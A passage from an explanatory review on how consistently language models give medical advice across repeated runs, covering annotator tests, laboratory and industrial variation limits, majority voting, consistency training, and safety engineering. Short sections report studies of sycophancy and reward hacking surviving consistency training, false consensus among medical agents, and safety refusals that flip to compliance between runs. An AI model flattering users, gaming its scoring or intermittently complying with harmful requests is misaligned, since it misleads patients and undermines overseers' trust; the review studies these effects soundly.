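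They also warn against treating the existing method as the truth. A new test often makes the same errors as the old one, which makes the new test look more accurate than it is, and when the two differ, the old one isn't always right. The same criticism applies to studies that score a model by how often it agrees with a tumour board.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for researchers who want a model to label data in place of people. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 cases, and works as follows:

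1. Leave out one person. For each case, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of cases on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The researchers set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for members of the public.
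4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for testing several people. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 cases, a doctor matches her colleagues better than the model does on 20, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the doctor's share is 0.88 and the model's is 0.80. The model wins with ε at 0.2 but not at 0.1, because the data are good evidence that the doctor's lead is less than 0.2 (t = −2.1) but not that it is less than 0.1.

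Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with models that are now out of date. In one dataset, six people with relevant training had scored photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six, and GPT-4o won against none. The models passed the test on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

The allowance is hard to defend for medical advice. Calderon and colleagues justify it by the cost of human labour, which is reasonable for labelling data. But it gives the loosest limit where the model would replace experts, and mistakes there often do the most harm. The pass mark of one half has a similar problem, and Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter one when the stakes are high.

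Several of the same researchers published a successor in November 2026. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human answers to each case, replace one of them with the model's answer, and compare the agreement in the two panels using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by no more than 10%:

largest acceptable fall in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the humans)

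About 100 cases are often enough for the test. The researchers could check it against known answers on a set of everyday photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The formula allows a larger fall when people agree less, so a useless model can pass when agreement is very low. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the humans was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

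The stroke thrombectomy study meets that condition, with a kappa of 0.38, but the clot study doesn't, with a kappa of 0.12. If we treat 0.12 as alpha, the test would let agreement fall to about 0.03. Replacing one clinician in three with random answers in the same proportions would leave agreement at about 0.04, so random answers would pass. A comparison with clinicians is therefore least useful for the decisions on which clinicians disagree most.

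Both annotator tests use one model answer per case. To include the effect of sampling variability, a tester has to use the answers from a single run, because taking the majority answer across several runs would hide changes between runs.

### Whether human noise is an acceptable standard

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein regard noise as a fault to be reduced. In their view, the finding that specialists reverse a quarter of their decisions shows a fault in how they decide, and a limit of 25.5% would build the same fault into a new system.

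The reply is that patients already face this noise. If a hospital rejects a model with 20% disagreement and relies instead on a clinician with 25.5%, patients get less consistent decisions. This reasoning holds if the model would replace only that clinician's judgment, but it fails if a guideline, a colleague's review or a team meeting already removes some of the noise, because the model should then be compared with the clinician's judgment combined with those checks.

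The variation among clinicians works best as an upper limit for a model. If a model varies more than the clinicians it replaces, it makes care less consistent, which is a good reason to reject it. Staying below the limit only shows that the model is no worse in this respect, and the hospital may have good reason to require more.

Fahed and colleagues give a reason not to set the limit at zero for every case. They argue that disagreement about treatment can reveal gaps in medical knowledge, and that doctors need not remove it through consensus meetings or guidelines that lack evidence. A model that gave the same advice to every patient whose best treatment is uncertain would look more certain without having better evidence.

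### Limits in laboratory medicine

Medical laboratories have set limits on random variation for decades. If a laboratory tests a healthy person's blood every week, the results change partly because the body changes and partly because the measurement is imprecise. Laboratories express both kinds of variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. *National survey on internal quality control for tumour markers in clinical laboratories* gives the usual rule for a desirable test:

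CV of the measurement < 0.5 × CV within a person

The corresponding factor is 0.75 for minimum performance and 0.25 for the best. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so a test exactly at the desirable limit increases the total variation in a person's results by 12% (√(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12). The increase is 25% at the minimum standard and 3% at the best. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* lists a desirable limit of 2.2% and a minimum-standard limit of 3.3%, which imply within-person variation of about 4.4%.

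An advice system that produces an urgency score could follow the same rule. If a stable patient's score varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons other than sampling, the standard deviation between runs should stay below 4. Two runs on the same patient would then usually differ by less than 11 points.

The analogy has a serious flaw. Within-person variation in creatinine comes from the body, but a model's score also changes when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words, and that is partly a fault of the model. If a hospital counted this change as natural variation, it would set a looser limit for a model that was more sensitive to wording. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for a yes-or-no recommendation.

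The limits can also be impossible to meet. *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* (Jones, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports that blood sodium varies so little within a person that the minimum standard is a CV of 0.40%, while current tests average about 0.5%. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that limits are no longer practical tools if no manufacturer can meet them.

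Within-person variation is one of three grounds for setting a limit in *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), a consensus statement from a 2014 conference in Milan. The table lists all three, with counterparts for advice systems.

| Ground for the limit | Drawback in laboratory medicine | Counterpart for an advice system |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on patients' health | Works only where test, decision and outcome are closely linked | Harm caused by flips |
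| Variation within a person | Depends on good data from people in a steady state | Legitimate change in a patient's score |
| Best performance now achievable | May have no relation to what patients need | Variation of the steadiest current models |

The statement ranks the first two grounds highest and calls for anyone who proposes a limit to state the reasoning and the quality of the evidence. It also allows different limits for different uses of one test. A blood glucose test, for example, could have one limit in intensive care and another for people who monitor their own diabetes. By the same reasoning, a model that advises both specialists and the public could need two limits.

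*Internal quality control* explains that laboratories in practice base tolerances on biological variation more than on outcomes, because the effect of measurement error on patients is hard to establish. Asking clinicians how much error matters is easier but can mislead. Jones and colleagues cite a study of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in which clinicians often interpreted changes as important that were within the test's own variation.

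Jones and colleagues recommend considering all three grounds together, because each can show that a limit based on another is unrealistic or pointless. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, vary by 19.7% within a person and the tests vary by less than 3.5%, so measurement error adds less than 2% to the total variation, and a more precise test would barely reduce it. For a model, the equivalent check is to compare sampling variability with the variation caused by rewording the question. If sampling variability is small by comparison, a tighter limit on variation between reruns will hardly change the consistency users experience.

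### Gauge studies

Factories check measuring instruments with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. Several people measure the same set of parts several times with the same instrument. The analyst then divides the variation into repeatability (the same person remeasuring the same part), reproducibility (different people measuring the same part) and real differences between parts.

Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives the thresholds of the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body. A measurement system is acceptable if it accounts for less than 10% of the total variation and unacceptable if it accounts for more than 30%. Between those thresholds, whether it is acceptable depends on the use and the cost. These percentages compare standard deviations. Squaring them gives the equivalent thresholds for variances, 1% and 9%.

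In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024), Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 in September 2023. The model had to sort 391 invented casualties into four colour codes: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who could walk, and black for those not expected to survive. The casualties served as the parts and nine differently worded prompts as the people. Ten runs of each combination gave 35,190 answers.

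Repeatability accounted for 14% of the variation and reproducibility for about 4%. The model chose the same colour in all ten runs for only 49.3% of casualty-prompt combinations. In 2.8%, the ten runs included both red and black.

Franc and colleagues cite the 10% and 30% thresholds, and their total of 18% appears to fall in the middle band. But their shares for repeatability, reproducibility and differences between casualties add up to about 100%, which suggests they are shares of variance, because standard deviations don't add up this way. If so, and if the thresholds apply to standard deviations, the 18% corresponds to about 42%, which is clearly unacceptable. The model is now obsolete, but anyone who repeats the method needs to check which scale the thresholds refer to.

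The study also shows that limiting variation isn't enough to ensure accuracy. The prompt with the least variation between runs was correct 54.4% of the time, compared with about 72% for the two most accurate prompts.

Another objection is that the result, like the intraclass correlation, depends on how varied the patients are. In the earlier urgency score example, differences between runs would make up 24% of the total variation on a broad mix of patients, which falls in the middle band. On patients with similar complaints they would make up 71%, which fails. The thresholds also reflect the car industry's need for parts that fit precisely. Minitab compares them with criteria from the statistician D. J. Wheeler, who wanted to detect shifts in a process and put measurement systems with up to about 45% in the top class.

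### The expected loss from a flip

A limit based on consequences starts from the harm that the wrong option does. If m is the share of runs that recommend the worse option, then for each patient who follows the advice:

expected loss = m × (value of the better option − value of the worse option)

m is the minority share when the model's usual recommendation is the better one. This is a simple form of the first Milan ground, which includes decision analysis. *Outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Horvath, Bell and colleagues, 2024) describes such limits as how good a test needs to be to do more good than harm.

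The table uses invented figures for two patients.

| | Extra serious harms from the worse option | Share of runs that recommend it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close decision about a transfusion | 2 per 1,000 patients | 40% | 0.8 per 1,000 |
| Headache from a bleed around the brain | 200 per 1,000 patients | 1% | 2 per 1,000 |

The model gives the worse advice 40 times as often in the transfusion case, but the expected loss is less than half as large. A single limit on flips would be far too strict for the first patient or far too loose for the second.

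The formula also shows that consistency does harm when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model told the headache patient to stay at home in 60% of runs, the expected loss would be 120 per 1,000. Making it always give that answer would raise the loss to 200. For cases with a known right answer, the limit should therefore apply to wrong answers instead of flips.

In a grey-zone case, nobody knows how much the options differ in value. Suppose the evidence is equally compatible with one treatment causing 20 more harms per 1,000 than the other and with it causing 20 fewer. Choosing at random then causes no more expected harm than always choosing the same treatment, even though one of the treatments may be much worse. Doctors who are uncertain in this way may enter patients in a randomised trial. But unlike a trial participant, a person who gets advice from a chatbot has normally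 not agreed to a random choice and may not know that chance played a part. Nor does anyone normally learn from the results, as doctors do in a trial.

### Fairness and reversals during care

Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't reflect whether identical patients get different advice. The objection to such differences seems weak when the options are equally good, because a lottery gives everyone the same chance. A lottery is arguably fairer than the present situation, in which the choice of doctor or hospital can determine the advice. The objection is much stronger when one option is worse, because some patients then suffer a harm that others in the same position avoid purely by chance.

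The average can also hide differences in what people want. Two treatments may be equally good for patients as a group, while one is clearly worse for a patient who fears a stroke more than a bleed. If the prompt includes this preference and the model's recommendation still varies between the two treatments, the loss for that patient is larger than the average.

Repeated consultations are a more serious omission. Suppose ward staff ask a model every morning for five days, in a new session each time, whether a patient should take apixaban, and the model advises against it in 20% of runs. The chance that the advice changes at least once is 67%, and the expected number of day-to-day switches is 4 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28.

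Stopping and restarting a blood thinner can be worse than either taking it continuously or not taking it at all, so switching adds a loss that the formula omits. To keep the chance of any change in advice over five days below 10%, no more than about 2% of runs could contradict the usual advice. This assumes that the patient's condition stays the same and that the model has no access to its earlier recommendations.

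### What regulators require

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers measure both repeatability and reproducibility. Shyr and colleagues quote its definitions of these terms, which set no threshold for how closely results must agree, so a manufacturer still has to choose and justify one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, and it doesn't define consistency as agreement between runs. A provider could argue that a system complies because its average accuracy is stable, even if its advice to the same patient often changes from one run to the next.

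The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 draw on an older EU directive that requires manufacturers to design programmable devices for repeatability, reliability and performance suited to their intended use. The directive sets no numerical limit either. Whether medical device rules apply also depends on what the manufacturer intends a product for, so they generally don't cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if people ask it about their health.

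US rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA '88, set numerical limits on a test's total error. The Chinese survey of tumour markers used one-third and one-quarter of those limits as standards for random variation. Regulators can set such limits for blood tests partly because the result is a number. For advice, they would first have to define which differences between answers matter.

### A worked scheme

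The following scheme is an illustration, not a recommended standard. It sets one limit from the consequences of a flip and another from the human reference, then uses the stricter of the two. Suppose a hospital accepts an expected 0.2 additional serious harms per 1,000 patients. Dividing 0.2 by the difference in serious harms per 1,000 patients between the options gives the first limit, which is the largest acceptable share of answers recommending the worse option.

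| Type of case | Assumed extra harms from the worse option | Limit from consequences | Limit from clinicians | Limit adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 200 per 1,000 | 0.1% | Not used | 0.1% wrong answers |
| Settled by a guideline | 10 per 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% wrong answers |
| Grey zone | 1 per 1,000 | 20% | 15% | 15% minority answers |

The clinicians' figure for guideline cases comes from the cancer centres, 98% of which followed a firm recommendation against chemotherapy. Their figure for grey-zone cases comes from the clot study. If 15% of runs give the minority answer, two runs disagree 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), which matches the clinicians' reversal rate.

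The accepted loss is a value judgment, and it strongly affects the emergency limit. A hospital that accepted 1 harm per 1,000 would allow 0.5% wrong answers in emergencies. The other two limits would not change, because they depend on the human reference. If clinicians will consult the system repeatedly about the same grey-zone patient, the 15% limit would fall to about 2%, as in the apixaban example.

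To show that the system meets the emergency limit, the hospital would need about 3,000 runs with no dangerous answer. For the guideline cases, about 150 runs without an error would be enough. For the grey zone, five runs on each of 60 cases would be enough if the measured disagreement is no higher than about 20%.

Someone also has to sort the cases before the test. In the thrombectomy study that Fahed and colleagues describe, the researchers sorted patients by the entry criteria of earlier trials. Patients who met the criteria were clear candidates for treatment, and the grey zone was patients with a blocked artery whom those trials had excluded, such as people over 80. When a hospital's reviewers can't decide which category a case belongs in, the hospital could assign it to the stricter one.

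The three models in the aneurysm study would meet the grey-zone limit on their measured averages, as would Gemini 3 Pro in the study of Korean cancer patients. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would narrowly exceed the limit in the Korean study, at about 26% disagreement, and GPT-4o would clearly exceed it. But both studies included patients for whom the right choice was probably clear. The 2% limit would apply to those patients, and neither study reports its results in a way that shows whether any model met it.

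## Reducing the variation or showing it to the user

If a system's answers vary more than its tolerance allows, the operator can make them agree more often or leave the variation and show it to the user. Agreement may rise because the model is less likely to give the minority recommendation, or only because the user no longer sees that recommendation.

| Way to increase agreement | Main cost | Effect on a case where runs split 55 to 45 |
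|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | None for most models | The leading answer appears more often, so the split is harder to detect |
| Vote over several runs | One model call per run | The model is unchanged, but only the operator sees the split |
| Vote over several models | A call to each model | The split between models replaces it |
| Guideline text in the prompt | Longer prompts, and upkeep of the documents | It narrows if the guideline settles the case |
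| Fixed decision steps | Clinicians' time to write the rules | The written rule decides |
| Questions to the user | Time | It narrows if the missing fact settles the case |
| Training for consistency | Training, and new safety tests | It shrinks or disappears, even in repeated tests |

### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose the most probable tokens more often. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures. Each answer had to list three diagnoses, with the most likely first. The first diagnosis was always right at temperature 0 and right 89.4% of the time at 1.0. Across the repeated answers, the average number of different diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to 26.25 (the minimum possible was 3). Accuracy fell from 100%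 to 70.4% on a bile duct infection but stayed at 100% on carbon monoxide poisoning.

The diagnosis the model gave most often was correct in all four cases, so less randomness meant fewer errors. If that diagnosis were wrong, a lower temperature would make the error more frequent.

Temperature 0 can also degrade the output of small models. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* used 0.6 instead because some small models repeated characters endlessly at 0.

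### Voting over several runs

In a majority vote, the system runs the model several times, codes each answer into a category and returns the most common one. If a single run gives the majority answer with probability p, and there are two options, a vote of five gives it with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.8, this is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94.

| Chance that one run gives the majority answer | Chance that a vote of five gives it | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
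|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 48% | 43% |
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 50% | 48% |

Voting helps least where the advice is most divided. If a single run gives the more common answer 80% of the time, a majority vote over five runs gives it about 94% of the time. If a single run gives it only 55% of the time, reaching 94% would take about 245 runs per question.

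Majority voting works best against rare errors. If the model tells a patient with a bleed around the brain to stay at home in 1% of runs, a vote of five runs gives that advice about once in 100,000 times. This holds only if every such patient faces the same 1% risk. If the model instead always fails on one wording in a hundred, the vote changes nothing. If 60% of runs give the wrong advice, the vote gives it 68% of the time, which raises the expected loss in the earlier example from 120 to about 137 serious harms per 1,000 patients.

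The average rate of disagreement doesn't show how much a majority vote across runs would help. Two runs of GPT-4o disagreed on 32% of the Korean cancer patients. If its recommendations for every patient were split 80–20 between two treatments, a majority vote of five runs would cut the disagreement to 11%. If they were split evenly for 64% of the patients and never varied for the rest, the disagreement would stay at 32%.

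*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) shows that close votes can be unstable. In its test, a model answered each of 1,000 reasoning questions 16 times. On 201 questions, the top two answers were no more than six votes apart, and 16 further runs changed the winner on 33 of them.

The runs can happen in parallel, so a vote adds cost but little delay. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that votes this way on each element of a classification. When two options tie, the software takes the first in sorted order, so a three-to-three tie between levels 2 and 4 always comes out as 2. The result looks stable, but the choice between the tied levels has no basis in the patient's case. Also, when a system votes only on the main recommendation, the dose and warnings still come from whichever run supplies the text.

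### Combining different models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, the part that repeats in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. It found that combining answers reduces the share of error due to variance. Combining repeated runs of one model can't remove its bias, but another model might have a different bias.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common, as do models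 from the same developer.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more unanswered.

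Some medical systems have several copies of a model play specialists who discuss a case before deciding. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases from six such systems. In 98.42% of them, agents repeated their first opinions instead of re-examining the evidence, and in 5.11% a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. An automated auditor made these judgments, and when checked against experts, it reported false failures more often than it missed real ones.

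### Guidelines and fixed steps

Putting a guideline in the prompt should make its recommendation more probable, but the evidence that this makes runs agree is weak. Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, asked two models 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, three times each, with and without guideline excerpts. With the excerpts, the share of fully consistent answer pairs rose from 66.7% to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 80.4% to 78.4% for GPT-4o. Despite the paper's title, neither change in consistency was significant.

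Many products search a guideline for relevant passages and add only those to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, asked such a system the same question about drugs after heart bypass surgery 100 times at temperature 0. Five answers contained claims that the retrieved passages did not support. When the question came after ten exchanges on related topics, the number rose to 40. The search had used the whole conversation and fetched less relevant passages, so the researchers recommend searching with only the latest question. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false; in the published example, the answer gave a recommendation a grade that the passages didn't state.

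Retrieval can also lead more models to the same wrong answer. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 34 models the same evidence report for each of 169 radiology questions. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and their answers varied less, with median entropy falling from 0.48 to 0.13. But on 11 questions, more models agreed on a wrong answer than before. A misleading passage could have the same effect on repeated runs of one model, though the study compared models rather than runs.

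Fixed decision steps reduce variation by leaving less for the model to decide. For the apixaban question, the model might only record when the bleeding stopped, how well the kidneys work and how high the risk of stroke is. A rule written by clinicians then produces the recommendation. Runs can still differ if the model misreads the record, but extracting facts is fairly stable. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, GPT-4o extracted facts from veterinary records with an average kappa between runs of 0.98 at temperature 0 and 0.93 at temperature 1.0.

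The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that structured prompts and retrieval made cancer treatment advice more accurate than plain questions did. Its figures for agreement between repeated queries, from 32% to 100%, come from different models and cancers, so they don't show how much structured prompts and retrieval affected consistency. A fixed rule doesn't make the choice in a grey-zone case better justified, but people can read the rule and challenge it.

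### Asking for missing facts

Two runs may disagree because each fills a gap in the question with a different assumption. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a Qwen model correctly answered 58% to 69% of the questions in three medical datasets when it had limited patient information, and 86% to 91% when it had all of it. A question counted as correctly answered if at least two of four runs were right.

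Getting a model to ask for the missing facts is harder. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes earlier work in which simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. *MedClarify* (2026) reports better diagnoses from an agent designed to choose questions that reduce uncertainty.

These studies measured accuracy, and Landon and colleagues list the effect on reproducibility as a question for future work. Asking the user questions could increase or decrease reproducibility, because two runs that ask different questions will receive different information. A fixed list of questions for each type of decision would avoid this difference between runs.

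### Training for consistency

Training can make agreement itself the goal. One method, which *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes, samples N answers to a question and rewards the model for low entropy:

p̂(y) = (number of runs that answer y) / N

reward = Σ p̂(y) log p̂(y)

The consistency reward is highest when all N answers are the same, and it is calculated without a known correct answer, so a model that told everyone to see a doctor would get the maximum reward. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for consistency training, therefore combines this reward with an ordinary objective based on known answers or an external reward.

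In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 open models that they had first trained to misbehave in specific ways. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of experiments. All seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. In this test, sycophancy meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces stable behaviour and weakens fragile behaviour. A medical model that tends to accept patients' own explanations of their symptoms might therefore do so more reliably after this training.

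Training a model to answer more consistently changes its probabilities but adds no medical evidence about a grey-zone case. If training turns a 55–45 split into near-certainty, even 100 runs won't reveal that the choice was close. With a majority vote over five runs, the operator can still see that the count was three to two.

### When disagreement signals an error

Showing users how the answers split is most useful when divided answers are more often wrong, as they are on many medical questions. *Mind the Gap* found that semantic entropy, which measures how far answers differ in meaning, was a useful signal of error for nearly all the models it tested. The radiology filter that Wienholt and colleagues tested relies on the same link between disagreement and error.

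Variation between answers is a poor sign of error when a model has learned a mistake. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, ran Qwen3-8B eight times on each question in a medical exam set. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such errors.

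Wang and colleagues tried to detect unanimous wrong answers by retrieving documents that argued against the unanimous answer and having the model answer eight more times. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones. They combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. When the system answered only a little over half of the questions with unanimous answers, its error rate on those it answered was 9.0%, down from 13.4% when it answered them all.

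Chandak and colleagues found that agreement between runs is also a poor guide to whether experts agree, even though the models they studied often acknowledged values on both sides. A display showing that ten of ten runs agreed could make a dilemma that splits physicians 18 to 7 look settled. Identifying grey-zone cases requires guidelines or surveys of clinicians as well as reruns.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives a particular answer. If four of five runs agree, the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A user may also misread "80% of runs agreed" as an 80% chance that the advice is right.

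### How people respond to conflicting advice

A display could instead show both options with the reasons for each. Landon and colleagues asked models whether to restart apixaban after a bleeding ulcer. Answers in favour emphasised that doctors had stopped the bleeding, while answers against emphasised that the ulcer needed time to heal. A doctor could weigh these reasons against what the patient wants.

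Evidence on how people would use such a display is indirect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Explanations made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. These contradictions were also within one answer rather than between runs.

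Making people less confident doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered people's average confidence rating from 5.24 to 4.20 but had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

Reasons can also persuade people of the wrong option. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a model. When the advice cited a source, physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But those who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, however, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a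 randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

None of these experiments showed people how many runs had agreed. A direct test would give clinicians the same cases with one answer, a count of the runs supporting each option, or both options with reasons, and compare their decisions.

### Passing a case to a person

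A system can also withhold its advice and refer the case to a clinician. If it did so whenever five runs were not unanimous, it would refer 5% of cases where a single run gives the usual answer 99% of the time. It would refer 67% of cases where that rate is 80%, and 93% where it is 55%. The other 7% of cases in that last group would still reach the user as unanimous advice.

This rule never catches errors the model makes in every run. For emergencies, the safer trigger is the symptom itself, such as a sudden severe headache, whether or not the runs agree.

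Referring a case to a clinician doesn't guarantee a stable decision, because clinicians also reverse their own choices. But a clinician can gather new information, which may resolve a disagreement that running the model again on the same text cannot.

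## Whether consistency should count as a safety property

A safety property is a condition that a system must meet before anyone relies on it, because people could be harmed otherwise. Buyers can trade an ordinary quality, such as speed, against price or convenience, but not a safety property. If consistency is a safety property, a hospital should reject an advice system whose answers vary too much, even if it is more accurate than its rivals.

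### The precedent from safety engineering

Engineers who design dangerous machinery already require consistency. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling. Flight-critical software in the United States must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Rail standards require predictable signals so that two trains never get conflicting routes, and nuclear safety systems must activate the same way every time, within tight time limits.

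Part of the reason is probably that testing alone can't establish the failure rates these industries need. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also have to reason from the design, which is much easier if the software always does the same thing given the same input.

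This reasoning carries over only partly to language models. An engineer can read flight software and work out how it will handle an untested input, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Even if a model always gives the same answer to one description of a patient, a slightly different description may lead to different advice.

Consistency also matters for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. Two patients who had identical symptoms but received different advice could likewise complain of unfair treatment. But the difference wouldn't harm either patient if both were given equally good treatments, and a system that treated them identically could still give both dangerous advice.

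### Refusals that change between runs

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may refuse a request on most runs and comply on others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

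| Condition | Requests on which the label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| All 20 answers | 18–28%, depending on the model |
| Five answers at temperature 0 | 5–12% |
| Five answers at temperature 1.0 | 13–24% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average for all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Grader errors also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, the label for one model's answers changed on 81 requests, and on at least 9 of them the grader had labeled identical texts differently.

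The models were least consistent where the right response is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of the requests that involved copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm, although 15 is a small sample.

Testing a model with one run per request can give misleading results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0.

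Broadwater compared 3 runs with 100 runs on about 90 safety-related requests, all at temperature 0. All four models failed at least once on more requests in the 100-run test. The failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 1.3% of answers were harmful, but the failure rate rose to 7.8% when Broadwater also counted gibberish and answers that should have been refusals.

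That model's overall failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop probably reflects fewer garbled answers rather than fewer dangerous ones. Still, the temperature that gives the steadiest answers doesn't always give the fewest failures.

Both studies give good reasons to test safeguards with many runs. They are weaker evidence that consistency itself is valuable. A model that complied with every harmful request would be perfectly consistent, so the important measure of a safeguard is how often it fails.

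### Reliability and safety as separate measures

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, and safety as another. They used twelve metrics to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

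| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | 4 |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | 3 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 3 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | 2 |

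The safety score combines its two metrics:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. The overall reliability score averages only the other three dimensions. It excludes safety because the worst harm is rare, so an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

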